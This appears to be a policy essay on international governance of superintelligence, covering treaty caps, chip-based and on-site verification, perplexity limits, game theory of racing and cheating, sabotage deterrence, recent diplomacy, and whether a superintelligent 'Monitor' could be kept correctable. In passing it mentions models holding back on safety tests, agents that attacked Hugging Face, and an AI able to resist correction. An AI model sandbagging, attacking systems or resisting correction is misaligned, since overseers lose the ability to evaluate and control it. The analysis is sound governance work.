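If sanctions and diplomacy fail, the draft allows members to sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike, and other members agree not to retaliate. Members may also take these actions against countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Such actions can start a war, yet the draft requires only "credible evidence" of a violation. Accurate inspections would therefore not only expose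 violations but also protect compliant countries from mistaken strikes on ordinary data centres.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree on methods for superintelligence. Governments would also need to be able to prevent misuse and theft, and a single project under global monitoring would need to be ready to proceed with care. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment and concentrated power first. The articles set no date or test for ending the halt, and amending them requires both the American and the Chinese vote, so either government could keep the halt in place long after the other thought it safe to end.

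### Two other designs

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a much looser limit. No AI system could use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total for training and running, a thousand times the MIRI cap and more than any model had used when he wrote. He worries that people cannot control something that thinks much faster than they do, so he would also cap speed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do on the assumptions above. Companies would have to report systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

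Aguirre would enforce the caps mainly through the chips. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. A monitoring station could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal. If the chip returns a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could resist a determined government to take another two to five years to develop, and want inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, although Aguirre's version might be enough to control companies.

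Aguirre concedes that caps on computing power alone would probably not prevent AGI. He also proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, all three at once, so that their developers would pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers of narrower or more passive "tool AI" would face lighter rules.

He expects tool AI to provide most of what people want from AGI, but accepts that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone would still benefit, because people can build superintelligence later if it proves safe. That is plausible for a five-year delay. But about 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a twenty-year halt. Nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could have saved, but "almost everyone" overstates how many people would benefit after a halt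 that long. The deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented are a stronger reason to set clear conditions for ending a halt than to refuse one, since a superintelligence that nobody can control could kill those people too.

In AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' computing power, so a country that tried to race ahead would risk losing the data centres it needed.

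This design responds to the fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule everyone else. If many companies have similar models and everyone can read the research, a single government or chief executive would find it much harder to take over. MIRI's draft would also make computing power easier to disable by moving chips into known sites. Scher and colleagues mention mutual off switches as an optional extra.

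| | MIRI draft | *Keep the Future Human* | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Prevent superintelligence and full AGI, keep tool AI | Reach superintelligence slowly, in 2040 |
| Cap on training | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations, including use | Gradual increases |
| Research | Bans on work that advances general AI | No general ban | All AI research public |
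| Main check | Inspectors at registered clusters | Security features in chips | Openness and verification |
| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Withheld licences, legal penalties | Destruction of the cheater's computing power |

The designs differ most on research. *Plan A* would publish the methods that the MIRI draft would ban. Openness lets governments see what everyone is doing, but it would also teach a hidden project how to do more with fewer chips. It is therefore better suited to cases where governments can find nearly all the chips, while a research ban offers some protection if they cannot. *Plan A* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast, and calls for something like it soon. It predicts that companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, so a deal in 2029 could come too late.

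### What a nuclear-style inspectorate could check

*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders in May 2023, suggested that the world would eventually need an agency for superintelligence something like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits, test whether the projects met safety standards and restrict how companies used their systems. The proposal combined measuring a project's resources with judging whether its systems were safe, which are very different jobs.

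The IAEA is good at measuring resources. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to figures compiled by Scher and colleagues. An AI agency could count chips and measure electricity in much the same way. Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make in large quantities.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did. Inspectors could therefore fit network cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for practical large-scale training. The cables would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use. Inspectors could also rerun a sample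 of declared jobs to see whether the results match.

Safety tests are much less conclusive. They can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails a test may still have it, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts, the model may have held back, or someone may later find a way to draw the ability out. In August 2026, even with full access to Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Foreign inspectors would know a model less well than its developer and have less time to test it, so they could not certify that it lacked a dangerous ability.

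Secrecy would further limit verification. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic had invited METR to do the study, and a company would be far more reluctant to show the same evidence to an inspector from a rival state.

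AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that better inspectors could not make up for. Physics sets how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. A stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied without limit. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their weapons and put most of its inspections on everyone else, while an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first. The treaty has been useful even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew and tested one. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be catastrophic, an AI treaty could not allow even one such failure.

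An "IAEA for AI" is a sound model for tracking chips and checking large training runs, but a poor one for deciding whether a finished system is safe.

### Perplexity as a limit

Computing power is only a proxy for ability, so OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure closer to what a model has learned. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as the measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safety methods improve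 and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each new word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its average loss over *N* pieces is:

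*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p<sub>N</sub>*)

Perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*. If a model gives the correct next piece probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on three successive predictions, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better prediction generally requires more knowledge of the text's subject, so loss is a good guide to how much a model has learned in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

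Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can also change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable.

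His examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, support the first point well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability. Its o3 model, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, had a worse loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A rule against training models to a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

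Loss would also be hard to use in a treaty because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code. Outsiders can therefore compare the trends but not the numbers. Inspectors would need a common text that no developer had seen, and would have to replace it whenever it leaked into training data.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to game but gives companies more to dispute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to limit the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, while leaving room for safety research and some work on products. They would generally count unclear cases toward the limit, so that companies cannot escape it by renaming their work. An inspector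 could check this limit against a company's computing records, although someone would still have to judge what each job was for. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, which is one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Keeping a cap up to date

Recent progress makes any fixed cap on computation look unreliable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss can fall because of more computation or better methods, but only better methods weaken the cap. If better methods explain much of the acceleration, the threefold yearly gain that treaty designers assume from them is too low.

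The MIRI cap is quickly becoming less effective, even at the old rate of a threefold gain each year. At that rate, methods have improved about fourfold since August 2025, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could now match one that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> then. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so a cap chosen to exclude that model would now allow a slightly better one. If methods had instead improved tenfold a year, the same run could match one of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

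Perplexity would be more useful for adjusting such a cap than for replacing it. Inspectors could take two models trained a year apart with the same amount of computation and test them on a text that neither developer had seen. If the newer model predicted the text much better, training methods would have improved and the cap should fall. Inspectors would need separate tests for gains from reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues already have their technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. In an emergency, its director could lower a cap immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

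## Why states and companies would join an agreement and keep to it

Inspectors can enforce a cap on training only where governments have accepted one, and most governments will accept one only if they expect to be better off under it. Whether they expect this depends partly on what they think their rivals will do and partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

### When racing pays

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, because both keep the benefits of safer AI. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, their gains mostly cancel out and each gets 1.

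If racing is safe, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a 15% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 20 points. This risk lowers each country's average result by 3 points. In the table, A's result comes first.

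| Choices | Racing is safe | Racing has a 15% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A races | 5, 0 | 2, −3 |
| Only B races | 0, 5 | −3, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

Racing alone is now worth less than holding back together, so neither country would want to break a pact that it trusted the other to keep. But if A expects B to race, A still loses less by racing too. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt, and it can settle into either restraint or a race. If *q* is the chance of disaster and *t* is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, A should hold back when:

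*t* > 1 / (20*q* − 1)

At a 15% risk, restraint is worthwhile for A only if A thinks B is more likely than not to hold back. At 30%, a one-in-five chance that B will hold back is enough. At 10% or below, restraint isn't worthwhile for A even if A is certain that B will hold back.

The two governments also have to agree on how great the danger is. If A puts the risk at 15% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Evidence that raises B's estimate, such as a shared test of a dangerous model, may therefore do more good than any reassurance about A's intentions.

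A frightened government might even hold back alone. In this example, that makes sense if A's entry would add more than five percentage points to the risk, perhaps because close rivals cut corners. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent draws the opposite conclusion. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead.

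*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most reason to skimp on safety. An agreement under which countries reported their progress without limiting it could therefore make a race worse.

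Companies face much the same game, and competition law makes cooperation harder because it often forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. But a government can change the payoffs for all companies at once, so a company that would not pause alone can sincerely ask for a law that makes everyone pause. States have no such authority above them, but they can make membership more attractive by sharing chips, medical AI or other benefits. If holding back together were worth 4 points instead of 3, restraint could be stable at any risk above 5%, rather than only above 10%.

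### When cheating pays

A country that joins may still cheat in secret. Let *G* be its gain if nobody finds out, *F* the penalty if somebody does, and *d* the probability of detection. If a cheater who is caught gains nothing, keeping the agreement pays when:

*dF* > (1 − *d*)*G*

This is the same as *d* > *G*/(*G* + *F*). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, the chance of detection must exceed one third. That may be achievable, because a secret project has to stay hidden until it finishes. If spies and inspectors together have a 5% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it within eight months is about one in three. Forcing cheaters to use small, slow clusters therefore helps even when no single inspection is very reliable.

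Superintelligence could change this calculation by giving its owner a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on every other state. If the gain were 1,000 and the penalty still 20, detection would have to be more than 98% likely. For a one-in-three chance of detection to be enough again, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000, twice the value of the advantage, and it is hard to think of a trade sanction that severe. The winner might also be able to stop anyone from imposing the penalty, so *F* could shrink towards zero as *G* grew.

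Governments usually keep agreements partly because they will need the other side's cooperation again. A state with a decisive advantage would no longer need that cooperation. If such an advantage is possible, punishing a state after it has gained one is nearly useless, so other countries have to find and stop any project seeking one before it succeeds.

Fear of losing control reduces the temptation to cheat. A government that expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to destroy its builder along with everyone else has nothing to gain by finishing first, and may keep the agreement even if detection is poor. None of these numbers can be measured, and leaders may overrate their own engineers' ability to control such a system. But the formula does show why a treaty's members need to believe that the danger is real and that inspectors would catch violations.

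### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can deter states from trying to gain control of the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain such control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

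A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that great powers already have these options, so MAIM describes the present situation and does not need a treaty. They still want governments to make it more stable, for example by spelling out the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

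Critics doubt that a state would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to strike before any attack, on evidence that may be wrong. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI companies are fairly easy to spy on and that deterrence can work without a precise red line.

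The sabotage might also fail. If spies find 80% of dangerous projects and saboteurs stop 80% of those, the racing state still has a 36% chance of success. If success is worth 1,000 points, the attempt is worth 360 on average before any penalty. The state could improve its odds by keeping copies of its model in several places or burying its data centres, which would also make the copies and data centres harder for inspectors to find. Supporters of MAIM can answer that saboteurs may try again, and that even a delay gives diplomats time. That is a fair reply if the project is months from success, but not if it is days away.

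*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also raises the concern that strikes on data centres could lead to war. An American president might treat the bombing of a data centre in Texas as an attack on the United States, wherever it ranked on an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would be tempted to strike anyway if the alternative was permanent domination by a rival, and that it is therefore better to prepare for this openly. They are probably right about the temptation, but that does not mean leaders would keep the violence limited.

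Accidents would make matters worse. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead hit a Chinese military contractor, officials in Beijing might have had four days to decide whether America was attacking them before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The threat of sabotage would be safer as a backstop to an agreement with a known cap and working inspections, because both sides would then know what would provoke sabotage.

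### Written commitments and spoken ones

By early December 2026, no government had agreed to limit how capable its AI could become. The texts and talks that autumn dealt with easier issues.

| Agreement or proposal | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Written, in separate lists from each government | More talks by November, and a channel for AI incidents |
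| US–China understanding on military AI, November | An American official's spoken account | Human involvement in at least major military operations |
| Paris Call, November | Written declaration without penalties | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of risks, protected channels for whistleblowers |
| Manchester Compact, for 2027 | British proposal | Nothing yet |
| UN global framework, within a year | Appeal by the Secretary-General | Nothing yet |

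The September texts came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump went into the summit wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said this was China's position too. Officials from the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

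Each government then published its own list of results, and the two lists nearly match on AI. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), both sides agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to a channel for AI incidents. The White House's list differs mainly in vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's list calls it AI throughout.

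The two matching texts are good evidence that both governments meant to accept the same terms, but those terms were modest. The governments promised to exchange views, which neither has to act on, and to open a line of communication. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

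Even so, the channel could be useful in an assurance game. If a rogue agent launched an attack, a prompt message that the American government was not responsible might prevent a mistaken reprisal. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the dialogue to go further, with the countries exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods might bring their estimates of the danger closer together, but the speech does not commit either country to doing so.

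### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Later in the interview he described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. The meaning of "involved" also matters, because an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is in a sense involved.

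According to China's account, the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military AI and no session of the new dialogue. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

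An earlier American promise is better documented. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding would go further if both governments confirmed it, because it would also cover conventional forces.

Neither promise slows the race to superintelligence. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still build the most powerful AI it could. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree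 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but without a text nobody can hold either leader to them.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered a different group ten days before Shenzhen. The version of the Paris Call in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing. The list was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and omits "verification" from the priorities the signatories call urgent.

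The verbs show how much each party gave up. Developers *commit* to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so each developer can argue about what is appropriate. Governments *commit* to offer safe channels for whistleblowers, but only *recognize the need* for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage. Everyone recognizes the value of doing more on incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

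One clause looks much stronger. It commits the signatories to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. It also provides for official oversight and independent evaluation by third parties. But in a country without binding standards for frontier models, signatories may have little to comply with.

The declaration has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA objected that it cannot be enforced. In the compliance formula, *F* is little more than embarrassment, and *d* depends on what companies choose to reveal. The signatories may still keep their promises, because doing so requires little of them. OpenAI, for instance, built a central stop system after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

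George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway. Perfect compliance with the Paris Call would be weak evidence that the same parties would obey a cap on training. The declaration could still help by giving employees a promise to cite, and by getting companies used to common tests that a later treaty could make compulsory.

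### Proposals from Britain and the UN

Britain signed the Paris Call and wants to go further. It planned to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

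The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to global regulation could limit the compact to what his government already accepts. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Britain would have a stronger case if its own companies already had to follow the rules it was recommending.

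A week before Burnham's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can convene governments but cannot bind them, and the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. Guterres's deadline puts some pressure on governments to negotiate, but they would face no formal penalty for missing it.

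### A UN agency or a small coalition

The Millennium Project has asked experts what form a global body should take. It first asked 55 specialists from countries including the United States, China and Russia 22 questions about the move to AGI. Then, in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), it reported on a larger "real-time Delphi", an online survey in which participants can see one another's answers and revise their own. Panellists from dozens of countries rated possible rules and five models of global governance. In one model, a UN AGI agency would take the lead while existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union handled some of the work. Another would put the most powerful chips in a limited number of internationally supervised centres.

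The panel disagreed about which model would work best and reached no consensus on a UN-led agency. The study is useful as a list of what such an agency would need, including powers and functions that diplomats might overlook. It is much weaker evidence that an agency would succeed, because participants did not speak for their governments and could rate an inspectorate highly without having to persuade any government to admit inspectors.

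A small coalition would avoid some of this difficulty. Very few countries can train frontier models, so an agreement among them would cover most of the immediate danger, and a few governments can agree on an inspection method faster than 193. Members could also give other countries a reason to join. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and by 2009 every member of the UN had joined. Similar trade restrictions would suit AI chips, which come from a few companies.

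However, universal bodies have advantages over a coalition. States that had no part in writing the rules may resent them, and a state outside the coalition could rent land and sell electricity to a company trying to escape the rules. Scher and colleagues expect outsiders to catch up within a couple of years, so a coalition could start small but would have to grow quickly.

An agreement also has to start with the right members, the United States and China. The Paris Call has more signatories than a treaty between those two would have, but it does not address the main race between states. If the two governments trusted each other's inspectors, they could do more to slow that race than the other 191 members of the UN. So far they have agreed only to keep talking and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

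## What civilizational governance would require

Suppose the United States and China agreed to a halt, kept it for twenty years, and then built a superintelligence that did exactly what its operators asked. Someone would still have to decide what to ask. If it obeyed one president, that president could use it to run an army, read every message and stay in office for life. Engineers could truthfully call the system safe, but most of humanity would have no say in how the president used it.

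*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this the risk of human takeover. It rejects the common view that everything depends on alignment and that, once AI is aligned, people can leave their other problems to it.

### Five functions

The phrase "civilizational governance" is more useful as a list of functions:

- authorising development, which means deciding whether anyone may build superintelligence, and on what terms
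- preventing whoever controls it from seizing power
- sharing the benefits
- settling the status of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own
- keeping decisions reversible, so that later generations can change course

No existing procedure could authorise superintelligence on behalf of humanity. The American and Chinese governments represent about a fifth of the world's people, and voters elect only the American one. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development, but a petition counts only supporters. If every state had to agree, any of them could block the decision, but a simple majority would let very small countries outvote most of the world's population. One answer is to require approval from a majority of states that together contain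 most of the world's people. The Council of the EU uses a similar rule for many of its laws.

Seizing power would be easier than in the past because it would take fewer helpers. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an automated army loyal to one person would remove that check. An insider could also hide instructions in military AI before a government started using it, and a leading company might build its own army. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

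Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn offer a second framework for sharing the benefits in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They ask which way the unusual features of superintelligence should push policy, whatever political views a person starts with. They call the result a "vector field", after the maps of arrows that physicists use to show the direction of a force at each point. A libertarian and a socialist would start with very different tax rates, but both would have reasons to move towards wider sharing, because superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk that few people chose and could create so much wealth that sharing it would cost little.

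World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If superintelligence raised it tenfold, 1% of the total would give every person about $1,450 a year. This approach indicates the direction of change but not the amount, and Rost notes that it does not specify the conditions an arrangement must meet.

Governing digital minds may be the hardest of the five functions, because nobody knows what makes something conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to make the evidence worse. Companies that sell AI companions will want them to act as if they have feelings, while developers may find it convenient to train other systems to deny having any. A system's statements about itself would then be weak evidence of whether it is conscious.

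Mistakes about whether AI systems have feelings could be serious in either direction, since people might create vast numbers of suffering minds or give legal rights to systems that feel nothing. Voting rights would be especially risky. If each copy of a system had one vote, a system that started as one copy and doubled every week would outnumber humanity after 33 weeks. Economic rights are less clear-cut, because they could help AI systems gain power but might also give them less reason to deceive people by letting them pursue their goals openly.

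### A century of change in a decade

Governments usually have decades to work out such questions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think they may have less time because AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. They base this on an estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Around the time they wrote, the computation used in frontier training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, on top of the gains from better algorithms.

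While AI does only a tiny share of research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI did as much research as all human scientists one year and ten times as much the next, total research effort would rise from 2 to 11 times the human level, more than a fivefold increase. Discoveries would not rise as fast, since some experiments take a long time however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

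To show what this would do to politics, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

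AI advisers could help people decide faster, so some problems can wait until those advisers are available. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two main reasons why other problems can't wait. Some will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does. It will be too late to solve others by then, because early choices set precedents, institutions take years to build, or people have already learned who is winning. For example, a country has a good reason to promise to share while it doesn't know whether it will lead or lag, but a much weaker reason once it is clearly ahead.

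Applied to the five functions, this reasoning suggests the following:

| Function | Can it wait for AI-assisted institutions? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising development | No | People must decide before the system exists |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | Whoever seized power could block later safeguards |
| Sharing benefits | Only the details | Promises are easier to get before anyone has won |
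| Status of digital minds | Mostly, with temporary protections | Research may help, but early laws and products set precedents |
| Keeping decisions reversible | No | Nobody can add an expiry date to a choice that is already permanent |

### A superintelligence with limited authority

Governments might go beyond AI advice and give a superintelligence some authority of its own. Rost examines a cautious version of this idea, which he calls bounded superintelligent authority. An arrangement must meet five conditions to qualify:

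1. An AI system that is far more capable than any person or institution, across many areas of government, has a defined role in a structure with several levels.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified area, such as checking compliance with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
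5. The arrangement ends unless people periodically renew it.

Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if alignment mostly worked.

Imagine a system called Monitor, whose only job is to check whether countries are obeying a cap on AI training. Rost applies the six dimensions he uses for human institutions, and sorts the failures into three kinds:

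| Kind of failure | Dimensions | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Accountability, corrigibility | Better technology |
| Structural, but open to better design | Subsidiarity, resilience | New institutions, such as courts that enforce the mandate |
| Structural, and in need of new theory | Legitimacy, non-domination | A new account of what makes power acceptable |

"Contingent" is a generous label for corrigibility. Monitor would have to accept correction that it could resist. It might do so because it valued being corrected, but ensuring that would require engineers to solve the alignment problem. It might have built-in controls that it could not bypass, but nobody has shown how to build these for a superintelligence. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the first condition. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that Monitor would accept human control because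 it judged people's trust helped it govern well.

The two failures that need new theory would remain even with better technology. The philosopher David Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the idea that knowing best gives someone the right to command. A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no right to order the patient to eat it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines people as free when no one has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, so even a perfectly kind Monitor would dominate people if they could not effectively challenge it.

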